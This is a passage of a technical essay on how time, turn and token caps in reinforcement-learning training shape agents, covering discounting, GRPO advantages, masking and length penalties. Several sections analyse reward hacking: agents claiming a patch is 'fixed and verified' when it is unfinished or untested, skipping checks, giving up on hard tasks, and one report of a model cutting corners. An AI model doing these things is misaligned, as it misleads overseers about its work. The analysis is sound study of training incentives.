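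Whether the robot would dive at step 300 of a longer attempt should depend on how it tracks time. If it receives the remaining time as an input, and the developers enter the new limit, it has no reason to dive then. If it has instead learned to count steps from the start, it can't detect the new limit and may still dive. Pardo and colleagues didn't compare the two, but an explicit clock may be safer than a memorized one if the cap is likely to change.

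Giving the agent a clock also made training more reliable. It significantly improved performance in a comparison on 19 simulated-robot tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps. The agent without a clock often kept up at first, then stopped improving as it became good enough to reach the limit. With a discount factor of 1, training without a clock often failed completely. One Hopper agent trained this way learned to stand still and collect the small bonus for not falling over.

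### Random limits act as discounting

Developers could also vary the cap at random and hide it. Let $N$ be the number of steps an attempt runs, and let $S(t)$ be the chance that it is still running at step $t$. The reward at step $t$ counts only if $N$ is at least $t$, so the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} R_t\right] = \sum_{t \ge 1} \Pr(N \ge t)\;\mathbb{E}[R_t] = \sum_{t \ge 1} S(t)\;\mathbb{E}[R_t]$$

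where $\mathbb{E}[R_t]$ is the reward the agent would expect at step $t$ if nothing cut the attempt off. An unseen random limit therefore has the same effect on the agent's objective as a discount that multiplies each reward by $S(t)$. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, derive this for attempt lengths drawn from any distribution with a finite average. The weights for three kinds of limit are:

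| Limit | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 50 steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% chance of cut-off after each step | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Cap equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

A fixed cap of 50 steps gives full weight to every reward up to step 50 and none to later ones. A constant 1% risk of ending after each step gives $S(t) = 0.99^{t-1}$, which is ordinary discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) traces this equivalence to a 1970 book by Derman. Developers can therefore read a discount factor as the chance of continuing after each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average attempt would last 100 steps.

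If training discounts at 0.99 per step and also ends episodes at random with a 1% chance per step, the combined discount factor is $0.99 \times 0.99$, or about 0.98. This shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. Bootstrapping at the random cut-offs would avoid the extra discount.

A random limit removes the incentive for a last-minute jump, since no step is known to be the last. In the Last Moment problem with a 1% risk, a jump earns 1 and then loses 99 on average, so the agent should never jump. But a random limit also makes later rewards worth less throughout the attempt. Suppose a coding agent could submit a patch now with a 60% chance of passing the tests, or work for 20 more turns and raise the chance to 70%. If each turn carries a 1% risk of a cut-off that earns nothing, the agent has a 0.82 probability of completing the 20 turns. Waiting is then worth $0.82 \times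 0.70 = 0.57$, so it should submit now. Under a fixed cap that is still 30 turns away, waiting is worth the full 0.70.

Discounting and random cut-offs are exactly equivalent only on average, as Ribera Borrell and colleagues point out. Discounting gives a reward at step 50 a weight of 0.61 in every attempt. With random cut-offs, the same reward counts in full in 61% of attempts and is lost in the rest, so the agent learns from noisier data.

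### When elapsed time matters under a random limit

If the risk of an attempt ending is the same at every step, the agent doesn't need to track elapsed time. An attempt that has lasted 200 steps has the same chance of lasting ten more as one that has just begun. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that only a constant risk has this property. Under any other random limit, elapsed time helps predict how many steps remain, even if the agent never sees the cap. For example, if the cap is equally likely to be any number from 51 to 100, an agent at step 1 is certain to get ten more steps, but at step 90 its chance is only 1 in 11. Mandal and colleagues therefore allow the best policy to change over the course of an attempt.

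The risk itself may also be unknown. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, studied attempts that each have their own constant risk, which the agent can't see. If the risk follows an exponential distribution with average $k$, the weight on a reward at time $t$ becomes

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

This curve falls more slowly than ordinary discounting because the attempts still running at step 100 are the ones with a very low risk. With an average risk of 0.05, the weight at step 100 is 0.17, compared with 0.007 if the agent knew that the risk was exactly 0.05.

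Whether the risk is known can change the best choice. In Fedus and colleagues' test environment, the agent picks one of several paths, where path $i$ takes $i^2$ steps and gives a reward of $i$. With a known risk of 0.05, path 3 is best. With an unknown risk that averages 0.05, paths 4 and 5 tie for best with an expected reward of 2.22, compared with 2.07 for path 3. An agent that assumed a constant risk would therefore choose too short a path, although it wouldn't lose much in this example.

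### When behavior affects the limit

All of these results assume that the limit is independent of what the agent does. The derivation uses this assumption to separate the chance of survival from the expected reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the assumption in its definition of a random stopping time. In the setting of Mandal and colleagues, the environment draws the length at the start of each attempt, and the agent cannot change it.

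Real stopping times usually depend on the agent's policy, according to Ribera Borrell and colleagues. For a language-model agent that plans by the turn, the assumption that they don't holds under a cap on turns but fails under a cap on tokens. With a 32,000-token limit, an agent that writes 640 tokens a turn gets 50 turns, and one that writes 320 gets 100. The agent can therefore raise $S(t)$ by writing less, so $S(t)$ is no longer a fixed discount curve. Training under such a cap can reward brevity as well as speed. A limit on clock time has a similar effect, since an agent can get more turns by skipping a slow test suite.

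### Inferring a hidden clock

Agents that don't observe the time often do reasonably well, and Pardo and colleagues list several possible reasons besides long limits and strong discounting. The agent may rarely encounter the same state at two different times, or its observations may contain clues to the time. For example, a robot that runs at a steady speed can infer the elapsed time from how far it has gone.

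An agent with memory can learn to track time internally. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to watch two flashes on a screen and then wait as long as the gap between them before responding. The gaps lasted between 10 and 100 frames. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, learned this almost perfectly and could reproduce gaps it hadn't seen in training. Its internal activity rose steadily during the gap and fell at the same rate during the wait, like a counter.

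An agent with no memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. It moved its gaze along a fixed path across the screen, so the position of its gaze showed how much time had passed. An agent may therefore still be able to tell the time from the effects of its own actions, even if the clock is removed from its observations.

Using positions as a clock may require a suitable environment. In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) hid the oven timer in a small grid-world kitchen where the agent had to collect soup once it was cooked. Recurrent agents with enough memory learned to time the cooking, but the agent without memory showed only limited ability to do so. A grid of 12 or 15 cells has far fewer positions to use as a clock than a screen does.

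Language-model agents handle limits on turns much better than limits on clock time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate a job offer. With limits of 5 to 9 turns, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. When the agents were instead given a limit of 240 to 360 seconds and told about it only at the start, they reached a deal in 4%. Updates on the remaining time raised this to 32%.

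Poor timekeeping explains at most part of the gap. The agents also seem to have had trouble acting on the deadline. They were told that the simulation counted every 150 words as one minute, so they could have worked out the time from their own transcript. And a repeated reminder to act with urgency produced more deals than the countdown, even though it contained no numbers.

The amount of text in a transcript is only a partial guide to clock time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains that a model could estimate how long its own writing took if it knew its speed, but that it can't tell how long a user spent on a message from the message's length. The same is true of tool output, since a one-line test result may take a second or an hour to arrive.

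Newer agents can estimate elapsed time well when the transcript contains timestamps or other time cues. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three of them how long they had just spent on a task. With the full transcript, the estimates of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed the time cues, the factor rose to 5.4. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, it rose to about 2.6. This step also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, which may account for some of the lost accuracy, and much of the error came from short question-answering tasks.

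A model's internal state also contains some information about when it will finish. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a linear readout on the internal state of the open model Qwen3-32B as it solved grade-school math problems. The readout predicted how many tokens of the answer remained with an average error of 33 tokens, compared with 86 for a constant guess. It estimates where the model will stop by itself, so this result isn't evidence that the model tracks an outside limit.

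A language-model agent that has learned a fixed training cap from experience is effectively time-aware, even if its developers never gave it a clock, and it could learn its own version of Hopper's dive. If the developers drew a new cap at random for each attempt and kept it hidden, the agent would have no exact deadline to learn, but it would still favor earlier rewards because the attempt might end before later ones arrive.

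An agent can also misjudge how much of its context window is left. According to Fortune (2025), the AI company Cognition found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished as though it were running out of space, when it still had plenty.

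## Scoring a cut-off attempt as a failure

When a cap stops an attempt, developers using GRPO still have to choose a reward for it. The simplest choice is zero, the same as for a wrong answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes this rule in the training of a model by the AI company Reflection, where an attempt that uses up its budget ends and earns no reward for correctness. Because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, a zero acts as a penalty whenever another attempt in the group succeeds.

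### How a zero becomes a penalty

Take a group of eight attempts at one task. Three reach a correct answer, two reach a wrong one, and the cap stops the other three. The correct attempts earn 1 and the remaining five earn 0. The mean is $3/8 = 0.375$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$, which gives these advantages:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx +1.29 \qquad\qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = \hat{A}_{\text{cut off}} = \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77$$

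Training therefore discourages the three unfinished attempts as much as the two wrong ones, although nobody knows how the unfinished ones would have ended. If two of them would have succeeded with more turns, the group would have had five successes under a longer cap. Those two attempts would then have received +0.77 instead of −0.77, even though the model would have written the same text up to the old cap.

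The −0.77 applies to every token in the attempt. Over many groups, the positive and negative updates to steps that successful and unfinished attempts share roughly cancel. Habits that appear mainly in long attempts, such as running a slow test suite or rereading a file before editing it, get a net negative update.

The standard GRPO formula, as *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it, softens this slightly by dividing each attempt's contribution by its length. A token in an attempt that stopped at 4,000 tokens is then discouraged a quarter as much as a token in a 1,000-token wrong answer. Newer variants drop the division because it can encourage failed attempts to grow longer. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these variants, so the tokens of a cut-off attempt carry full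 weight.

### Rushing

Suppose a coding agent has written a patch. It can submit at once, with a 50% chance that the patch is correct, or check and repair it first, which raises the chance to 90%. Checking takes turns, and with probability $r$ the agent hits the cap before it submits. Submitting at once earns 0.5 on average, so checking is better only if

$$0.9\,(1-r) > 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r < 1 - \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.44$$

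If checking has more than a 44% chance of hitting the cap, training favors the quick answer. At a 60% chance, for example, checking yields an average reward of only 0.36, compared with 0.5 for the quick answer. Skipping the check is the right lesson only if the customer imposes the same cap. If the customer allows ten times as many turns, checking almost never hits the cap, and an agent that still skips the check succeeds 50% of the time instead of 90%.

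The habit can also spread to tasks where checking carries little risk. Suppose half the training tasks are small, with a 5% risk of hitting the cap while checking, and half are large, with a 90% risk. Checking earns 0.855 on the small tasks and 0.09 on the large ones, an average of 0.47. An agent with one habit for all tasks would therefore do better never to check. A capable model can usually tell a small repository from a large one and count its own turns, so it may learn to check only when there is room. How well it separates the two cases would have to be tested.

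GRPO also only raises the probability of things the model already does in some of its attempts, so it would not push an agent that always checked its work toward giving a quick answer without checking.

### Claiming completion too early

Suppose the agent is on turn 49 of 50 and the repair is unfinished. If it keeps working, it hits the cap and earns 0. If it submits what it has and reports that the bug is fixed, it earns 1 with probability $q$, the chance that the grader accepts unfinished work. Falsely reporting success therefore has the higher expected reward whenever $q$ is above zero.

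GRPO amplifies rare successes of this kind. Suppose none of the eight attempts in a group finishes the task. Four hit the cap and four submit unfinished work, but one of the submissions passes because the tests miss its fault. That attempt receives an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven receive −0.38 each. The advantage averages +0.38 across the four submissions and −0.38 across the four cut-off attempts, so the update favors submitting.

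With a perfect grader, $q$ is zero and the agent has no incentive to submit an unfinished patch, because it gets the same reward either way. But it still has an incentive to submit a complete patch that it hasn't tested. If the patch has a 50% chance of being right, submitting it earns an expected reward of 0.5. If the grader runs tests on the code and ignores the agent's closing message, "fixed and verified" earns the same reward as "I ran out of turns and haven't tested this", so the honesty of the message depends on what the model learned elsewhere.

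Developers can lower $q$ with some extra work. For Beam, Reflection had one AI agent try to write incomplete solutions that would still pass each task's tests, using only information the trained model would have. A second model examined submissions that passed during training, and any it classed as a successful exploit received zero reward. These checks probably catch the crude cases, but an unfinished patch that fails only in a situation nobody thought to test would still get through.

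### Giving up

Some developers score a cut-off below a wrong answer. Zheng, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks*, trained a small Qwen model to answer questions about long conversations by searching records of them, with a limit of 20 turns. A correct answer earned up to 1, depending on how closely its wording matched the reference, and a wrong answer earned 0. An attempt that reached the turn limit without an answer earned −1. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also gives −1 to any response that exceeds the maximum length, on the grounds that this is a worse failure than a wrong answer.

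Under such a rule, an agent can be better off quitting. Let $p$ be the chance that it succeeds if it goes on, and assume that it otherwise hits the cap. Going on earns

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

while quitting, or submitting any answer at all, earns 0. So quitting wins whenever the chance of success is below one half. For a cut-off penalty of size $c$, the break-even point is $p = c/(1+c)$, which is one third for a penalty of 0.5. With no penalty the break-even point is zero. An agent that scores 0 at the cap has no reason to give up on a hard task as long as it has some chance of solving it.

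The −1 also strengthens the pressure to rush. In the patch example, the expected reward for checking is now $0.9(1-r) - r$, so checking stops being worthwhile at a risk of 21% instead of 44%.

The GRPO advantages change too:

| Group of eight | Reward at the cap | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, 2 wrong, 3 cut off | 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 3 correct, 2 wrong, 3 cut off | −1 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
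| 0 correct, 5 wrong, 3 cut off | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0 correct, 5 wrong, 3 cut off | −1 | – | +0.77 | −1.29 |

The last row, where no attempt solves the task, is the most worrying. Scoring a cut-off attempt 0 there provides no training signal, while scoring it −1 reinforces wrong answers. Such groups become more common as the training tasks get harder.

How early the agent should stop searching depends on whether it can predict the cutoff. In Zheng and colleagues' set-up, an agent that counts its turns can search until the last one and then guess, since a wrong guess scores no worse than being cut off. But a full context window also ends an attempt, and an agent that can't predict when that will happen has reason to answer sooner. Scoring cut-off attempts as failures didn't prevent learning. On conversations held out from training, the share of answers that a judge model accepted rose from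 49% to 67%. We can't tell from that gain whether the agent also learned to guess, because a wrong guess and an abandoned search both count as errors.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies the same incentive in a controller that steers a language model's reasoning and decides when to stop it. A penalty for exceeding the token budget lets the controller gain by stopping early on questions it hasn't solved. To remove this incentive, the paper penalizes a wrong answer in proportion to the unused budget as well as any excess, with a 10% margin around the limit. However, on a question that the model can't solve at all, this reward encourages using tokens for no purpose.

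### Soft length penalties

Under a hard cap of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns full reward and one of 4,001 earns nothing. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) treats this as the simplest case of a length-based reward. Other rewards of this type decrease gradually as answers get longer.

The best-known slope comes from DAPO, a training recipe that Yu and colleagues developed for mathematical reasoning. For a response of length $L$, a maximum length $L_{\max}$ and a window of width $L_s$ before it, Lamb and colleagues give the penalty as

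$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le L_{\max} - L_s \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_s) - L}{L_s} & \text{if } L_{\max} - L_s < L \le L_{\max} \\[8pt] -1 & \text{if } L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

DAPO adds this length penalty to a task reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the maximum length is 20,000 tokens and the penalty grows steadily from 0 to −1 over the last 4,000. A correct answer of 18,000 tokens then loses 0.5 and scores 0.5. A wrong answer under 16,000 tokens scores −1, and a response that runs past the maximum without an answer scores −2. Within the maximum length, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, so the penalty encourages shorter responses before the limit is reached without favoring wrong answers.

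A weaker incentive to give up remains. If rewards are rescaled so that a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, an unfinished response earns −0.5. The break-even chance of success is then one third, and a model with a lower chance is better off giving any answer at all.

Reports on 2026 models describe several variants. According to Lamb and colleagues, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses a step penalty, under which an attempt that goes over budget earns −1 even if it solved the task. Moonshot trained a separate version of the model for each level of reasoning effort and then combined them into one. Beam gives zero reward to attempts that pass a hard cutoff and also applies a linear penalty on length, so the shorter of two correct solutions scores higher.

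*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) charges for every reasoning token from the first one. A response with $\ell$ reasoning tokens, produced at a requested effort level $b$, has its reward reduced by

$$\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0 \exp\left(-\frac{b - b_{\min}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length, $C_{\max}$ limits the total deduction, and $k(b)$ sets the penalty for each token, which falls exponentially as the requested effort rises. If $\tau$ were 25, the penalty for a token at the public "max" setting ($b = 100$) would be about 14% of the penalty at the "low" setting ($b = 50$). DeepSeek compares attempts only with others at the same effort level, so a high-effort attempt is never marked down for being longer than a low-effort one.

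A per-token penalty can make giving up worthwhile even if attempts that reach the cap are scored no differently. Suppose 5,000 more tokens would reduce the reward by 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1. Continuing raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, so a model with a 5% chance of rescuing a hard problem should stop. Once the deduction reaches $C_{\max}$, further tokens no longer reduce the reward, so this pressure to stop disappears for attempts that are already very long.

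These penalties don't necessarily make a model's answers shorter and shorter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training in which the mix of tasks changed five times. Between those changes, the median response length varied by at most a third, and late in training it varied by less than 5%. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, the finished model's results improved with more effort up to a high effort setting, where it solved 41% of the tasks.

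### Comparing the scoring rules

Lamb and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these rules for agents that take many turns. They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on the everyday app tasks of AppWorld and on BabyAI, a grid world described in text. They always told the agents their budget, which was set in turns, tool calls or tokens. They measured how often each agent solved a task within its budget, then calculated its average shortfall from the best method at each budget.

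| Rule | Success over budget earns | Failure over budget earns | Average shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the budget | cannot occur | 0 | 7.6 |
| Let the attempt continue, then give zero | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Let the attempt continue, then give −1 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Slope adapted from DAPO, starting at the budget | 1 falling to 0.5 | 0 falling to −0.5 | 14.0 |
| Linear price from the first action | 0.5 falling to 0 | −0.5 falling to −1 | 3.8 |

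Scoring a cut-off attempt as −1 instead of zero produced agents that kept to their budgets better but solved fewer tasks within them. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty made the agents hesitant near the limit. That is consistent with the scoring, under which failing within the budget is better than risking a cut-off. But the agents didn't necessarily give up, since they could also have failed by submitting hurried answers.

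Stopping attempts at the budget did worse than letting them run on for no reward. In both cases, an over-budget attempt earns zero and gets a negative advantage if another attempt in its group succeeded. When the attempt runs on, the text after the limit also goes into the update, so the model gets a direct signal against continuing past the budget. Generating the extra text takes computing time, which a real cutoff saves.

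The DAPO slope did poorly mostly because its penalty starts too late. In the original, the penalty reaches its full size at the maximum length. In this adaptation, it starts at the budget and reaches its full size at twice the budget. An agent that succeeds after exceeding the budget by 20% still gets a reward of 0.9, so it has little reason to stop in time.

The linear penalty did well even though it gives an agent reason to quit. An agent that uses its entire budget and fails gets −0.5, so it would do better to stop at once if its chance of success is below 50%. The payoff calculations show which way training pushes the agent, but the push may be too weak to matter on tasks that the agent can often solve. Most of the comparisons used a single training run per method, and the gap between 3.3 and 3.8 is too small to rank those two rules.

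### Token caps in single-answer reasoning

The clearest measurements of how a cap affects length and accuracy come from mathematics, where the model writes one long answer and the cap is measured in tokens. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small open reasoning model, on 40,000 competition problems. They capped answers at 4,000 tokens during training and gave zero reward to any that ran over, then tested the model with up to 32,000 tokens.

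| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% | 94.2% | 3,999 | 1,634 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.9% | 84.4% | 7,461 | 2,512 |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.9% | 5,199 | 2,058 |
| Olympiad | 58.2% | 60.5% | 8,837 | 2,592 |

Average length fell by 69%, and accuracy didn't fall on any of the five. The answers also stayed short when the model was allowed eight times as many tokens as in training. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, it used about a tenth of the 32,000 tokens available.

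Wrong answers shortened the most on AIME, from an average of 736 reasoning steps to 131, while correct answers went from 245 to 108. This could mean that the model learned to give up on hard problems, or that it stopped repeating unproductive reasoning. Accuracy held steady, so most of the lost steps were probably useless on these problems. However, the model may now give up on a few problems it used to solve and solve others it used to miss, which the averages wouldn't show.

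This result depended on three changes to the training algorithm. With plain GRPO and the same cap, accuracy on AIME kept falling as the answers got shorter. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this drop to noise, because abruptly cutting off many attempts made the rewards within a group vary more. Scaling the rewards over the whole batch of 512 problems, instead of within each group, raised accuracy by around 3% at about the same length.

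Another problem was clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. It affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of those were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to start a new line of reasoning. Loosening the upper limit kept the model exploring.

The remaining change was to discard groups in which every attempt scored the same and draw new problems. At the start of training, all 16 attempts earned zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because all 16 were too long. Later, all 16 were correct on close to 40% of problems, usually easy ones with short answers. In a run that kept these uniform groups, the model settled at about 2,000 tokens, half of what the cap allowed, so it was rushing more than the cap required. With the change, answers first got shorter and then grew again until they used the allowance.

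Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimization method matters more than the shape of the penalty. With their recipe, a hard cutoff, a cosine-shaped penalty and two others all fell on the same trade-off curve between length and accuracy. A cap can still lower accuracy, however. When they trained a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, with a cap of 6,000 tokens, its answers became 54% shorter and its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to public training data that was too easy for the model. Merging the trained weights with the original ones restored the score but lost a little of the reduction in length.

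Averages can also hide losses on the problems that need the most reasoning. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained models to reason before making a decision, with a length penalty that starts at a chosen token budget. For its 4-billion-parameter model, a budget of 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 2.5 points on examples where the model had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but lowered it by 5.9 points on examples where it had used 2,048 to 4,095. A budget of 512 tokens halved the length of the reasoning and lowered accuracy on the paper's main test to 52.9%, compared with 61.7% with no length penalty. But with no penalty, about a third of the responses hit the 4,096-token generation limit before finishing, compared with a tenth with a budget of 3,072.

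A poorly balanced length penalty can destroy a model's performance. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), the model solves several problems in one response under a fixed token budget. Training was stable with the budget alone, but with an explicit length penalty instead, the model learned to write almost nothing and its accuracy dropped to zero at both settings tested.

The follow-up, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), explains the difference through opportunity cost. Suppose four problems share a budget, each worth a quarter of the reward. A check that raises the chance of solving the first problem from 70% to 80% adds 0.025 to the expected reward if all four still fit. If the check pushes out the last problem, which had a 70% chance of being solved, the net effect is $(0.10 - 0.70)/4 = -0.15$. Extra reasoning therefore lowers the reward only when it crowds out another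 answer, whereas a per-token penalty lowers the reward every time.

The collapse suggests that a length penalty has to be small next to the reward for a correct answer. The first paper goes too far in concluding from it that hard limits are generally better than soft penalties. DeepSeek trained a leading open model with a per-token penalty, and in the comparison by Lamb and colleagues, a linear penalty did about twice as well as a hard stop.

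### When the cap is too tight to learn from

If every attempt at a problem hits the cap and scores zero, the model learns nothing from that problem, not even to rush or to give up. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe when this happens with one number, the relative budget:

$$\xi = \frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

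$H$ is the cap in tokens, and $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the average number of tokens the untrained model needs to reach its first correct solution. If a problem takes 10,000 tokens on average, a cap of 4,000 gives a relative budget of 0.4.

How many attempts succeed depends on both the average solution time and how much solution times vary. For the figures below, we assume that solution times follow a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and that their standard deviation is half their average. Wachi and colleagues also use a gamma distribution in part of their analysis.

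| Relative budget | One attempt succeeds | A group of 8 contains both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 71% |
| 1 | 57% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 85% | 73% |
| 2 | 96% | 29% |

Halving the relative budget from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the success rate more than sevenfold, because only unusually fast solutions still fit. Wachi and colleagues call this the deficient regime and show that the number of attempts needed to learn grows without bound as the relative budget approaches zero. In the balanced regime, where the relative budget is around 1, useful attempts are common and learning is most efficient. With an ample budget, training remains stable, but each round improves the model less.

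In their experiments, learning worked best at relative budgets between 1.5 and 2.0. The table suggests a value nearer 1 because it counts only success and failure. The theory, however, uses a reward of $H - T + 1$ for a solution at token $T$, so faster successes earn more, and the model still learns from a group in which all eight attempts succeed. With a plain reward of 1 or 0, the best cap may be somewhat tighter.

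A single cap gives every problem a different relative budget. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, a problem that takes 4,000 on average has a relative budget of 2, and one that takes 40,000 has 0.2. Training therefore gets many successful short attempts at the first problem and almost none at the second. Early in their training, Liu and colleagues saw that scoring zero on every attempt at hard problems biased the model toward easy ones it could already solve within the cap.

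Under idealized assumptions, Wachi and colleagues prove that the relative budget grows steadily over training because the model finds solutions in fewer tokens. A cap that is slightly too short at first can therefore become long enough without being changed, provided that some attempts succeed at the start. The theory doesn't cover problems that the untrained model would never solve at any length, and a longer cap wouldn't help with those.

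A penalty of −1 at the cap provides a training signal in the deficient regime, where the model has too little time to solve the problem, but the model learns to answer before it has a solution. If seven attempts at a hard problem hit the cap and one stops early with a wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65.

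## Excluding, resuming or estimating the value of cut-off attempts

Developers can leave a cut-off attempt out of the training update, let it finish in a later round, or score the part that exists, instead of scoring the attempt as a failure. The first option takes the least work, and researchers have tested it the most.

### How masking works

Leaving cut-off attempts out of the update is called masking. The attempts run as usual, and the training software gives attempt $i$ a mark of $M_i = 1$ if it finished within its limits and $M_i = 0$ if it didn't. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-o3*, write out the full objective for an agent with limits on both turns and context. Without the clipping safeguard, training maximizes

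$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sum_i M_i} \sum_i M_i\, \hat{A}_i\, \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i)}$$

Here $o_i$ is the text of attempt $i$, and the fraction compares its probability under the model being trained with its probability under the version that generated it. An attempt with $M_i = 0$ adds nothing to the sum, so training neither encourages nor discourages anything in it.

Developers must also decide whether the cut-off attempts still count, as zeros, in the group average behind $\hat{A}_i$. In the group of eight with three correct answers, two wrong ones and three cut-offs, the advantages are:

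| Treatment of the cut-off attempts | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero, no mask | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Mask, but count in the average | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Mask and leave out of the average | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |

If the cut-off attempts count toward the group average, that average is 3/8, and the five finished attempts have a mean advantage of +0.46. Training then favors finishing in general, even though it never directly discourages running into the cap. If the cut-off attempts don't count, the average is 3/5, the advantages of the finished attempts average zero, and training no longer favors finishing in general.

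Zeng and colleagues keep cut-off attempts in the average but divide by the number of finished attempts, which can give a single attempt a lot of weight. If seven of eight attempts hit the cap and one succeeds, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and as much weight as a whole group.

Masking doesn't fully neutralize a penalty at the cap either. A group might have five wrong answers, three cut-offs and no successes. If each cut-off earns −1 and still counts toward the group average, each wrong answer receives an advantage of +0.77, the same as it would without the mask.

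### DAPO, DeepSWE and Video-o3

*DAPO* (2025) introduced the practice of excluding cut-off attempts, which it called overlong filtering, for a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote mathematical solutions of up to 20,480 tokens. *DAPO* argued that a penalty at the cap can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which makes the reward noisy. Adding the filter to plain GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%.

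That gain may not hold with a stronger training method. *VL Norm* (2025) added the filter to the rest of the DAPO method and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle. The filter didn't help, and the model trained with it gave the longest responses of all the versions compared.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), not the benchmark of the same name, extended the idea to a coding agent. Its "compact filtering" masks any attempt that fills the context window, reaches the maximum number of steps or runs past 20 minutes. In this set-up, a cut-off attempt can also earn a reward it doesn't deserve, because the reward depends on whether the code passes its tests. An agent could fix the bug within ten steps without detecting that it had, edit unrelated files until the cap and still score 1. Training would then reinforce the unrelated edits along with the fix.

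With the mask, the agent can earn a reward only for an attempt it deliberately submits, and Together AI expects this to encourage testing. Giving zero reward to every attempt without a submission would also prevent rewards for accidental successes, and would still push the agent to finish.

Together AI trained a 14-billion-parameter model with and without the filter, and reports that the filter prevents or delays a collapse in training reward. The comparison doesn't cover the final benchmark score. Together AI also credits the filter with shorter outputs per turn and more turns per attempt, but it shows that trend only for a run with the filter on, so another part of the recipe could be responsible.

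Video-o3 answers questions about long videos by choosing clips to inspect more closely, with at most six turns in training. Zeng and colleagues took their mask for cut-off attempts from Mini-o3, a visual-search model. They did not test the mask separately, as Mini-o3's developers had. They combined it with a deduction that shrinks the bonus for a correct answer by 5% for every tool call beyond a reference number. Without this deduction, the number of turns grew out of control, and the model often hit its limit at test time without giving an answer. Accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points. A mask that removes the penalty for running long may therefore need some other check on length.

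### Why masking can lead to more cut-offs

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) explains the danger by splitting a model's success rate under a cap into two factors:

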